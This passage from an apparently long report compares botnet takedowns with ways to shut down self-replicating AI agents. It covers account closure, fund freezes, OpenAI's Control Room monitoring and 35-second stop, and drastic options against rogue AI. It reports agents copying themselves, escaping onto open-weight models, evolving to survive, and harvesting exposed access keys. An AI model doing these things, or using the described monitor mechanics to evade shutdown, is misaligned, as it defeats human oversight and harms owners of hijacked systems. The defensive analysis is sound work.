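Some of the domain names Conficker computed belonged to real websites. One was due to send Conficker's traffic to Southwest Airlines on 13 March, and millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed the site. The airline pointed the name at the Conficker Working Group's sinkhole in time. When a name's owner looked suspicious, registries took the site down without waiting for a court or regulator. The Rendon Group found only a few cases where registries had shut down a legitimate site, and the working group quickly restored those sites.

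The group made its most serious mistakes on 10 and 17 March, when it failed to register two names (three, according to another passage of the same study). More machines upgraded to Conficker C, which eventually reached nearly a million machines. On 1 April, the group blocked every name on the new list and nothing happened. A week later, the creators used Conficker C's peer-to-peer channel to install software that sent spam and sold fake antivirus protection. It was programmed to remove itself on 3 May.

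Nearly everyone interviewed said the group had succeeded in keeping the creators from controlling the botnet. This was true of the machines infected with Conficker A and B, which far outnumbered the rest, but the creators could still give orders to machines infected with Conficker C. It is also hard to know how much harm the group prevented, because the creators never seemed to try their hardest and the publicity may have scared them off.

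Members of the Conficker Working Group harshly criticized its effort to clean infected machines, which one called an "absolute failure." The group had no cleanup team until after 1 April, and its members contacted internet providers through personal connections rather than any system. The worm also blocked access to security companies' websites, and infected USB sticks reinfected machines that owners had just cleaned. Conficker also kept spreading by itself. In May 2009, Symantec estimated that it was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some it had infected before. This may help explain why Conficker declined much more slowly than GameOver Zeus, which reached new victims mainly through spam from another botnet and couldn't replace lost machines by itself.

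Many members had full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and at weekends. By late March, at least 300 people were on the mailing list, and some members worried that the worm's creators were reading it. The group split into smaller teams. Nearly everyone considered this an improvement, although the teams didn't always tell one another what they were doing. Some members thought that two or three paid staff could have caught the missed names.

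The US government had funded an important analysis of the worm's code but otherwise contributed little. One member described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge." Its cyber emergency team, US-CERT, joined the mailing list only in mid-March.

The registries also had to keep blocking domain names for as long as infected machines kept looking them up, and some countries eventually stopped blocking Conficker C's domains. The work took attention away from other threats. One member said that "one reason Zeus got so big was we were all working on Conficker."

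### Sending infected machines a removal command

Police who control a botnet's command server can sometimes order the malware to remove itself. Conficker's signature check prevented this, but police did it with three later botnets. The published figures measure different things.

| Botnet | When police sent the command | Reported figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotet | Early 2021, to take effect on 25 April | More than 50,000 | Systems redirected to police servers |
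| Qakbot | August 2023 | More than 700,000 | Infected machines the FBI had identified |
| PlugX in the United States | August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 | Computers and networks from which the FBI deleted it |
| PlugX in ten countries | By late December 2024 | 59,475 | Removal files sent to 5,539 addresses |

Emotet spread through infected email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the machines it infected. Emotet used several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of these servers and redirected the infected machines to their own servers. They also sent the machines a file that would remove Emotet three months later.

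Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, had good reason to wait before removing Emotet. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes its explanation that it needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and help users clean them completely. Emotet was harmless once it could contact only the police. If the police had removed it immediately, the machines would have stopped contacting the sinkhole, and nobody could have used its log to find their owners. Many of the machines probably also had other malware, installed by Emotet's customers, that the removal file would have left in place.

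The Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Frankfurt am Main, the German prosecutors' office involved in the case, explained that the police file ended Emotet's processes and stopped it from restarting, but quarantined the criminals' own file on the machine rather than deleting it. Quarantine protects the owner nearly as well as deletion.

Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it. Emotet's operators had lost their servers and access to their old victims' computers, but they still had their software and business contacts.

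The FBI and police in six European countries used a similar method against Qakbot, which also gave other criminals a way into infected machines. They gained access to its servers, redirected the bots to servers run by the FBI, and sent an uninstaller. The FBI said it had identified more than 700,000 infected machines, over 200,000 of them in the United States. That figure doesn't measure how many machines received the uninstaller. The police also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests. By December 2023, Qakbot was appearing in phishing emails again, although in small numbers at first.

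PlugX was a spying tool, and the version that police removed belonged to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the US government links to China. The French security company Sekoia discovered the group's control server in September 2023, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX already had a command for deleting itself, so the police only had to send it. According to the US Department of Justice, the FBI tested the command and confirmed that it didn't affect a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. The FBI then obtained nine warrants covering computers in the United States.

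Only the American PlugX figure in the table counts completed removals, and it counts computers and networks together. Figures from the other countries are harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports 59,475 removal files sent to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address. Many machines may have shared each address, or the police may have sent the file to the same machines repeatedly. These figures also can't show how many machines Mustang Panda later reinfected.

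### The dispute over changing other people's computers

Laws against hacking usually forbid anyone from running software on a computer without its owner's permission, whatever the purpose. Joffe, who helped lead the Conficker Working Group, argued in a Canadian newspaper in 2009 that such a law had done little to stop criminals but had kept scientists and governments from releasing "the equivalent of vaccines." The group's clean-up team had discussed unusual ways of getting the patch onto people's computers, but lacked the authority and resources to try them.

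Joffe's comparison leaves out consent. Most people choose to be vaccinated, but the owners of machines infected with Emotet didn't choose to receive the police file, and their machines were in many countries with different laws. The security company Malwarebytes called sending code through a botnet "a thorny topic" even when the intentions are good. American officials seem to have been wary too. According to SearchSecurity, the Justice Department stressed in an affidavit that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the Emotet file on a server overseas. But that same April, the FBI deleted hundreds of back doors that hackers had left on Microsoft Exchange email servers, with a court's permission but without the owners' consent.

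One answer to the objection is that an infected machine harms people other than its owner. It may send spam or help criminals attack a company while the owner doesn't know about the infection or ignores repeated warnings, as some of Conficker's victims did. Another answer is that the police are replacing or deleting software the owner never agreed to have. These are strong arguments for disabling the malware, but they don't justify looking through the owner's files or making unrelated changes.

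Removing the malware could also cause harm. Conficker infected computers connected to hospital equipment, where a faulty command could do more damage than a dormant worm. Testing reduces this risk but can't cover every machine. The risk is also lower when malware has its own deletion command, as PlugX did, because the police don't have to write a new program for computers they have never seen.

The FBI has sometimes done more than delete malware. In one case, hackers from Russian military intelligence had taken over a botnet of internet routers that used well-known default passwords. The US Department of Justice says the court-authorised operation copied and deleted malicious and stolen files, then changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. It also temporarily collected routing information, but not the contents of messages. Deleting the malware alone would have left the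 routers open to the same hackers. The firewall change was also reversible, which makes it easier to justify.

Secrecy is another problem. The FBI got its first PlugX warrant in August 2024 but delayed announcing the operation until January, according to The Record. It then notified the owners of infected computers through their internet providers. Announcing it in August could have given the hackers time to change their malware. But owners who don't know about an infection can't check what else the hackers did, so the police should tell them as soon as the operation ends.

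Germany is considering clearer rules. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill the government sent to parliament in June, would let two federal police forces, the BKA and the Bundespolizei, redirect malicious traffic and read, delete or change attack-related data on other people's systems. The BKA would need an estimated 264 more staff for its new powers. Bundespolizei officers would have to limit their changes to data connected with the attack as far as possible and normally undo them afterwards. They would need a court order for any intervention that made it possible to collect data from a private device without consent, and could intervene in this way only if there was an urgent danger, such as a threat to many people's systems. In an emergency they could act before going to court, but the order to intervene would lapse unless a court confirmed it within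 three days.

### Takedowns in 2026

On 31 August 2026, authorities from the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had survived for 23 years. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes Sality's long life to its lack of a central server. The defenders used much the same approach as against GameOver Zeus. *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* (Kitson, 2026) reports that US agencies seized domain names that supported the botnet, while CrowdStrike's analysts helped cut off the infected machines.

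Press figures for Sality's size differ widely. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports up to one million machines at its peak and more than 11 million addresses linked to it over time. Markovic's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026) reports just over 15,000 infected machines. The smallest figure may describe the botnet shortly before the takedown, in which case most of the machines had left the botnet before the police acted. The 11 million addresses were collected over years, so that count can't be the baseline for measuring the operation's success.

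The operation cut the machines off from new malicious software but didn't clean them. According to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*, the authorities were only beginning the longer task of finding and cleaning them. Data from the sinkhole should eventually show how quickly the machines are being cleaned, but after three months it is too early to conclude that Sality is permanently gone.

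Other operations have targeted businesses that sell malware or access to infected machines. In July, the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, a proxy network that hackers used, and a related botnet called Popa, according to *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026). Europol and national police forces have been running a series of takedowns called Operation Endgame. In June, they targeted three malware services, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, and recovered 27 million stolen logins, according to *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

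In November, police from nine countries acted against CastleRAT, Gootloader and, once again, StealC. They found 6.4 million stolen logins (Otto 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Counts of stolen logins don't measure how many machines the police freed, because one infected computer can hold hundreds of passwords. The fact that police had to target StealC again less than five months after the June operation is better evidence of what that operation achieved. It may have seriously damaged the service, but StealC stayed in business.

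## Shutting down AI agents that have no single operator

Botnet takedowns cut infected machines off from the criminals who control them. That wouldn't stop self-replicating agents that don't depend on anyone's orders. Defenders would have to take away something the agents need to keep running, such as a model, a machine or money. Many separate companies and owners control these things, and nobody can order all of them to act.

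### What defenders could take away

A renting agent pays an inference provider for its model, and a weight-carrying agent runs its own. In a mixed population, the copies on machines with GPUs run the model for the others. The table shows how each action would affect these three cases.

| Action | Who would have to act | Renting | Mixed | Weight-carrying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close an account or cancel an access key | Inference provider | Every copy using it loses its model | No effect | No effect |
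| Stop rented machines | Cloud or hosting company | Stops the copies there | Stops the copies there, and any that depend on them for a model | Stops the copies there |
| Freeze funds | Bank, card company or cryptocurrency exchange | Stops the agent paying for its model | Matters only if the agents rent machines | Matters only if the agents rent machines |
| Clean infected machines | Owners, or police with legal authority | Removes the copies there | Removes the copies there, and cuts off any that depend on them for a model | Removes the copies there |

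Inference providers can act fastest. By closing an account, a provider stops every copy that uses it, without having to find the machines the copies run on. But the provider may close the wrong account. At the error rates in the earlier example of a test for self-replicating agents, a provider that cut off every flagged agent would stop about 110 legitimate agents for each self-replicating one. A self-replicating agent may also be using someone else's account. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that searched public code repositories for exposed access keys. If an agent were using a stolen key, cancelling the key would also cut off the customer who owned it.

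Cloud companies can stop a machine quickly once they know which one to stop. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a LessWrong essay about agents that rent servers, considers this sufficient when an agent runs openly on an ordinary hosting service. The essay recommends that hosting companies plan how to detect servers that often call model providers and monitor those servers for signs of danger. Many ordinary customers also run such servers, so the monitoring would be most of the work. If the agent broke into the server it runs on, switching that server off would also take an innocent customer's website or database offline.

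Freezing funds works more slowly. According to the essay, credit cards would probably be fairly easy to block, but it is unclear how hard it would be to shut down a cryptocurrency token, which more of the agents would probably use. An agent could also keep running on prepaid credit. At the earlier estimate of $75 a day for a very active agent, $1,000 would last about 13 days.

If a weight-carrying agent is on infected machines rather than rented ones, removing it is up to the machines' owners, unless police do it for them. Cleaning can shrink the population only if owners typically find a copy before it has produced another. A copy that succeeded in 6% of its attempts to replicate, as Qwen did in Palisade's trials, and made an attempt every 45 minutes would produce another every twelve and a half hours on average. In the ten days that companies typically take to detect an intruder, it would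 produce 19 others. The real number would probably be much lower, because Palisade's targets were easy to find and break into.

*Personality Self-Replicators* also suggests shutting agents down through security flaws in their harness. This could in principle work on all three kinds of agent, but it is indiscriminate. The paper described the OpenClaw harness as the most popular software project on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026, so disabling every copy would mostly disable legitimate agents. It would also mean changing other people's computers without permission, which is as legally awkward here as it was with botnets.

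### Cutting off the model

Agents that need a frontier model have to get it from one of a few companies. *Signals in the Noise* predicts that this dependence will grow, because developers increasingly improve their models' answers by having them reason for longer, which takes a lot of computing power every time someone uses the model. It therefore predicts that stolen weights will matter less than access to a provider. If this is right, a few companies could stop the most capable agents without having to find any infected machines.

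*Personality Self-Replicators* partly agreed. In March 2026, it said that only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent working for long periods, but predicted that open-weight models would catch up. To some extent they already have, since the Toronto worm and Palisade's chain of copies both ran on open-weight models. Providers have no account to close for agents like these.

Agents that rent computing power can also change providers, so if one company closes an agent's account, the agent may just move to a competitor. Providers could prevent this by acting together, much as investigators disabled all the layers of GameOver Zeus at nearly the same time. But the agent would have a different account with each provider, so the providers would first have to work out that the accounts belonged to the same agent.

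These are good reasons to doubt that providers could end an outbreak by themselves, but they could still make it much less dangerous by cutting off access to frontier models. A model that fits on one GPU is usually less capable than a frontier model, so agents that had to switch to one would probably do less damage, even though they would still be running and could keep spreading.

Acting early could matter more than acting thoroughly. Agents can edit their own instructions, and their copies inherit the edits. *Personality Self-Replicators* warns that versions better at surviving and spreading would become more common, so defenders might be able to stop a population at first but not later. This is speculative, since many edits would make an agent worse. The nearest evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which small models did better at one task when earlier copies had left them notes. Those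 copies were learning from one another rather than evolving, but the result also suggests that a population could improve with time.

### Could governments shut down a hidden population?

In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR judged that authorities could not realistically shut down well-hidden groups of AI agents. This was a forecast about agents that didn't exist yet, and it depends heavily on how well they hide. The history of botnets offers evidence for and against it. Neither Sality nor GameOver Zeus had a central server, but Sality lasted 23 years, while GameOver Zeus's operator lost control within hours.

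Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) think that how hard it is to shut down such agents depends on where they run. Authorities could fairly easily find and switch off copies that are all in a few data centres, but tracking down copies on home computers or spread across a botnet could be "effectively impossible." This assessment comes from an appendix on emergencies in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper mainly about how governments could halt dangerous AI development.

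Barnett and colleagues suggest finding the machines by tracing IP addresses, with help from watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output) and software that detects AI-written text. Because IP addresses change, acting on an old one could disconnect a household that never had an agent. That is a worse error than counting a household twice, which only makes the total slightly wrong. Watermarks and text detectors could help show that an AI wrote something, but investigators would still have to find the machine it ran on.

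The paper also lists ways to slow the spread. Cloud companies, financial services and online job markets could check customers' identities or require proof that they are human, though identity checks would be a nuisance for people who use agents legitimately. Defenders could search widely for security holes before agents exploit them, and publicity campaigns could ask people not to cooperate with rogue agents. None of these measures has to work perfectly. If each copy would otherwise produce 1.2 others before somebody removed it, preventing just over a sixth of the new copies would make the population shrink.

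Removing the agents has to be much more thorough than slowing their spread. Suppose police cleaned 990 of 1,000 infected machines in one day. If the number of infected machines then doubled daily, the remaining 10 would become more than 1,000 within a week. Slowing the spread as well would give police more time to find the machines they had missed.

As last resorts, Barnett and colleagues mention shutting down parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic pulse (EMP) weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and deploying cyberweapons on a huge scale. They suggest these only as subjects for research and say it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely outside data centres. They also rate how ready governments are to use less drastic controls. Monitoring AI work at data centres faces no technological hurdles, but methods for monitoring or restricting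 consumer computers have no working prototypes. That is a serious gap if agents can run on household devices. Anthropic's experiment with TV boxes suggests they can, though the model ran very slowly.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines three drastic options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised "tool AI" deployed against the rogue AI. It considers what one government could in principle do quickly and alone against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe.

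Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that none of the three options was reliable. All had very uncertain effects and could cause catastrophic collateral damage, and the study warned of nuclear retaliation. The internet has no central switch, so shutting all of it down would be nearly impossible without devastating the economy, and a shutdown wouldn't clean any infected machines.

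Tool AI is the only one of RAND's options that seems suitable for a smaller outbreak, because nobody could justify an EMP or a global internet shutdown to stop agents that send spam or steal passwords. But if the tool AI had to enter infected machines, defenders would need permission from the owners or a court. Other investigators might also count the defenders' agents as part of the population, much as researchers studying the Storm botnet added to the confusion about its size.

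### Who could order a shutdown?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes how control over AI agents changes when the agents deal with other organisations. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can stop all of them. When several organisations bring agents to a shared platform, they agree on rules, but none can control the whole system alone. The open internet has "no central governing authority," so nobody can order a shutdown that every organisation would have to obey.

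Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction they study. A self-replicating population with nobody in charge is therefore harder than the cases their framework mainly covers.

Suppose a renting agent uses an American company's model, has broken into servers in Germany that belong to a Brazilian firm, and pays its bills through a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. An American court could order the model company to close the agent's account, but it would normally need help from other countries to get the servers cleaned or the money frozen. Even if all four countries were willing to help, they might take weeks to agree on what to do.

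Police and companies have dealt with similar problems when shutting down botnets. Sometimes they cooperated formally, and sometimes they relied on personal contacts, as the Conficker Working Group did. But they usually had criminals to pursue. If a population of agents began by mistake, there may be nobody to arrest, and police in a country with few infected machines may not consider it their problem.

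Governments might also disagree about who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who was behind the attack to shape the international response. If the agents had no operator, responsibility might lie with the person who launched the first one or the company that made the model, and neither may have intended an attack. A government that mistook such an outbreak for a foreign attack could lose the cooperation it needed to stop the agents.

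OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments require AI developers, inference providers, companies that deploy AI, and users to secure the systems they control. This requirement would make break-ins harder and clarify who is responsible for each system. It would be less useful once an outbreak had started, because some owners would not know their machines were infected and others would ignore warnings.

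### Proposals for monitoring and reporting

*Signals in the Noise* proposes an international body to look for AI systems that have escaped human control. Neither AI companies nor any single country would control it. The body would rely mainly on public data, and government AI safety institutes would help it get non-public information. The paper suggests that the body could start now with charitable funding, and that the most useful single step would be to secure steady funding from outside the AI industry.

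Such a body could raise the alarm, but it couldn't close an account or stop a machine. Its warning might also come late, because cloud companies and inference providers have most of the evidence that agents are copying themselves. The paper's proposal for formal data sharing between these companies and independent monitors therefore seems more urgent than the body. Without that sharing, a cloud company might notice suspicious new machines while an inference provider noticed a suspicious new account, and neither would know that the two were connected.

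OpenAI's *collective cyberdefense* calls for governments to strengthen the existing channels that they and companies use to share threat information, and to coordinate the response to incidents around the world. Using existing channels, such as Shadowserver's nightly infection reports, would be quicker than building new ones. But a report about AI agents might also need to include accounts and access keys, which companies may be more reluctant to share.

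Some developers must also report incidents by law. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The AI Act's usual deadline is 15 days, and the California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

OpenAI has also set deadlines for disclosing its models' misbehaviour to the public. According to Fried and Sabin, it will report cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, although OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. A self-replicating agent on other people's machines would probably be one of these complex cases. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said there is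 no industry-wide framework with explicit standards for disclosure.

An outbreak could grow a great deal before these deadlines. A population that doubled every three days would be 32 times larger after 15 days, and about 40 times larger after 12 business days, which are normally 16 calendar days. OpenAI could warn the affected companies before it told the public, and in an outbreak that private warning would matter more than the public announcement.

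A bigger weakness is that these duties fall on AI developers, who may not know about the outbreak. If an agent runs a downloaded model on hacked computers, the computers' owners or hosting companies are likely to notice first. Cybersecurity laws in some countries require certain companies to report break-ins, but those reports won't reveal an outbreak if the companies don't record whether an AI was involved.

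### Stopping an agent inside a laboratory

AI companies have much more control over agents that run on their own servers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the work its models do for research and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the same figure. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI also trains its models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

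A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how OpenAI's Control Room system works. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again.

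Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than the 30 to 60 minutes each replication took in Palisade's experiments, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring system triggers the shutdown. Some of the agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack ran for days, so a faster shutdown would have made little difference until somebody realised what they were doing.

Control Room also can't stop copies that run elsewhere on a different model. It works by refusing to run OpenAI's models, much as an inference provider does when it closes an account. If an agent escaped from OpenAI's laboratory and installed an open-weight model on somebody else's server, as Claude Opus did in Palisade's tests, the new copy could run without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI could stop the original agent within 35 seconds, but the copy would keep running. A copy that rented one of OpenAI's models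 through its public service would be easier to stop. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI says it can already take those services offline in an emergency.

### How would anyone know it had worked?

After a successful shutdown, defenders should see no more activity, but they might also see none because they can no longer observe the agents. The shutdown itself can cause this, because a provider that closes an agent's account also loses the log it was using to watch the agent. German police delayed removing Emotet partly to avoid this problem.

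Suppose defenders have a 2% chance each day of noticing any particular copy that is still running. If 10 copies survived the shutdown, the chance of seeing none of them for 15 days would be

0.98^(10 × 15) ≈ 5%

Fifteen quiet days would therefore be fairly good evidence that fewer than 10 copies were left. Ruling out even one remaining copy with the same confidence would take about 150 quiet days.

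This assumes that survivors are as easy to notice as the copies were before the shutdown, but they are probably harder to notice because defenders will have removed the copies that were easiest to find. If each survivor had only a 0.1% chance of being noticed per day, there would be an 86% chance that a group of 10 would go entirely unnoticed for 15 days.

Past cases are a reason for caution about treating a drop in activity as a lasting shutdown. Emotet returned within a year of its takedown, and the sudden fall in China's Conficker infections may only have reflected a move to IPv6. The silence on DseWiki could have meant a shutdown or just the end of a test.

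Defenders would learn more from a second source of data that the shutdown didn't affect. For example, they could ask owners to let them inspect machines known to have been infected. If a reliable test found no agents on 300 of these machines, chosen at random, defenders could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the known machines were still infected. This sample wouldn't cover infected machines that nobody had found before the shutdown.
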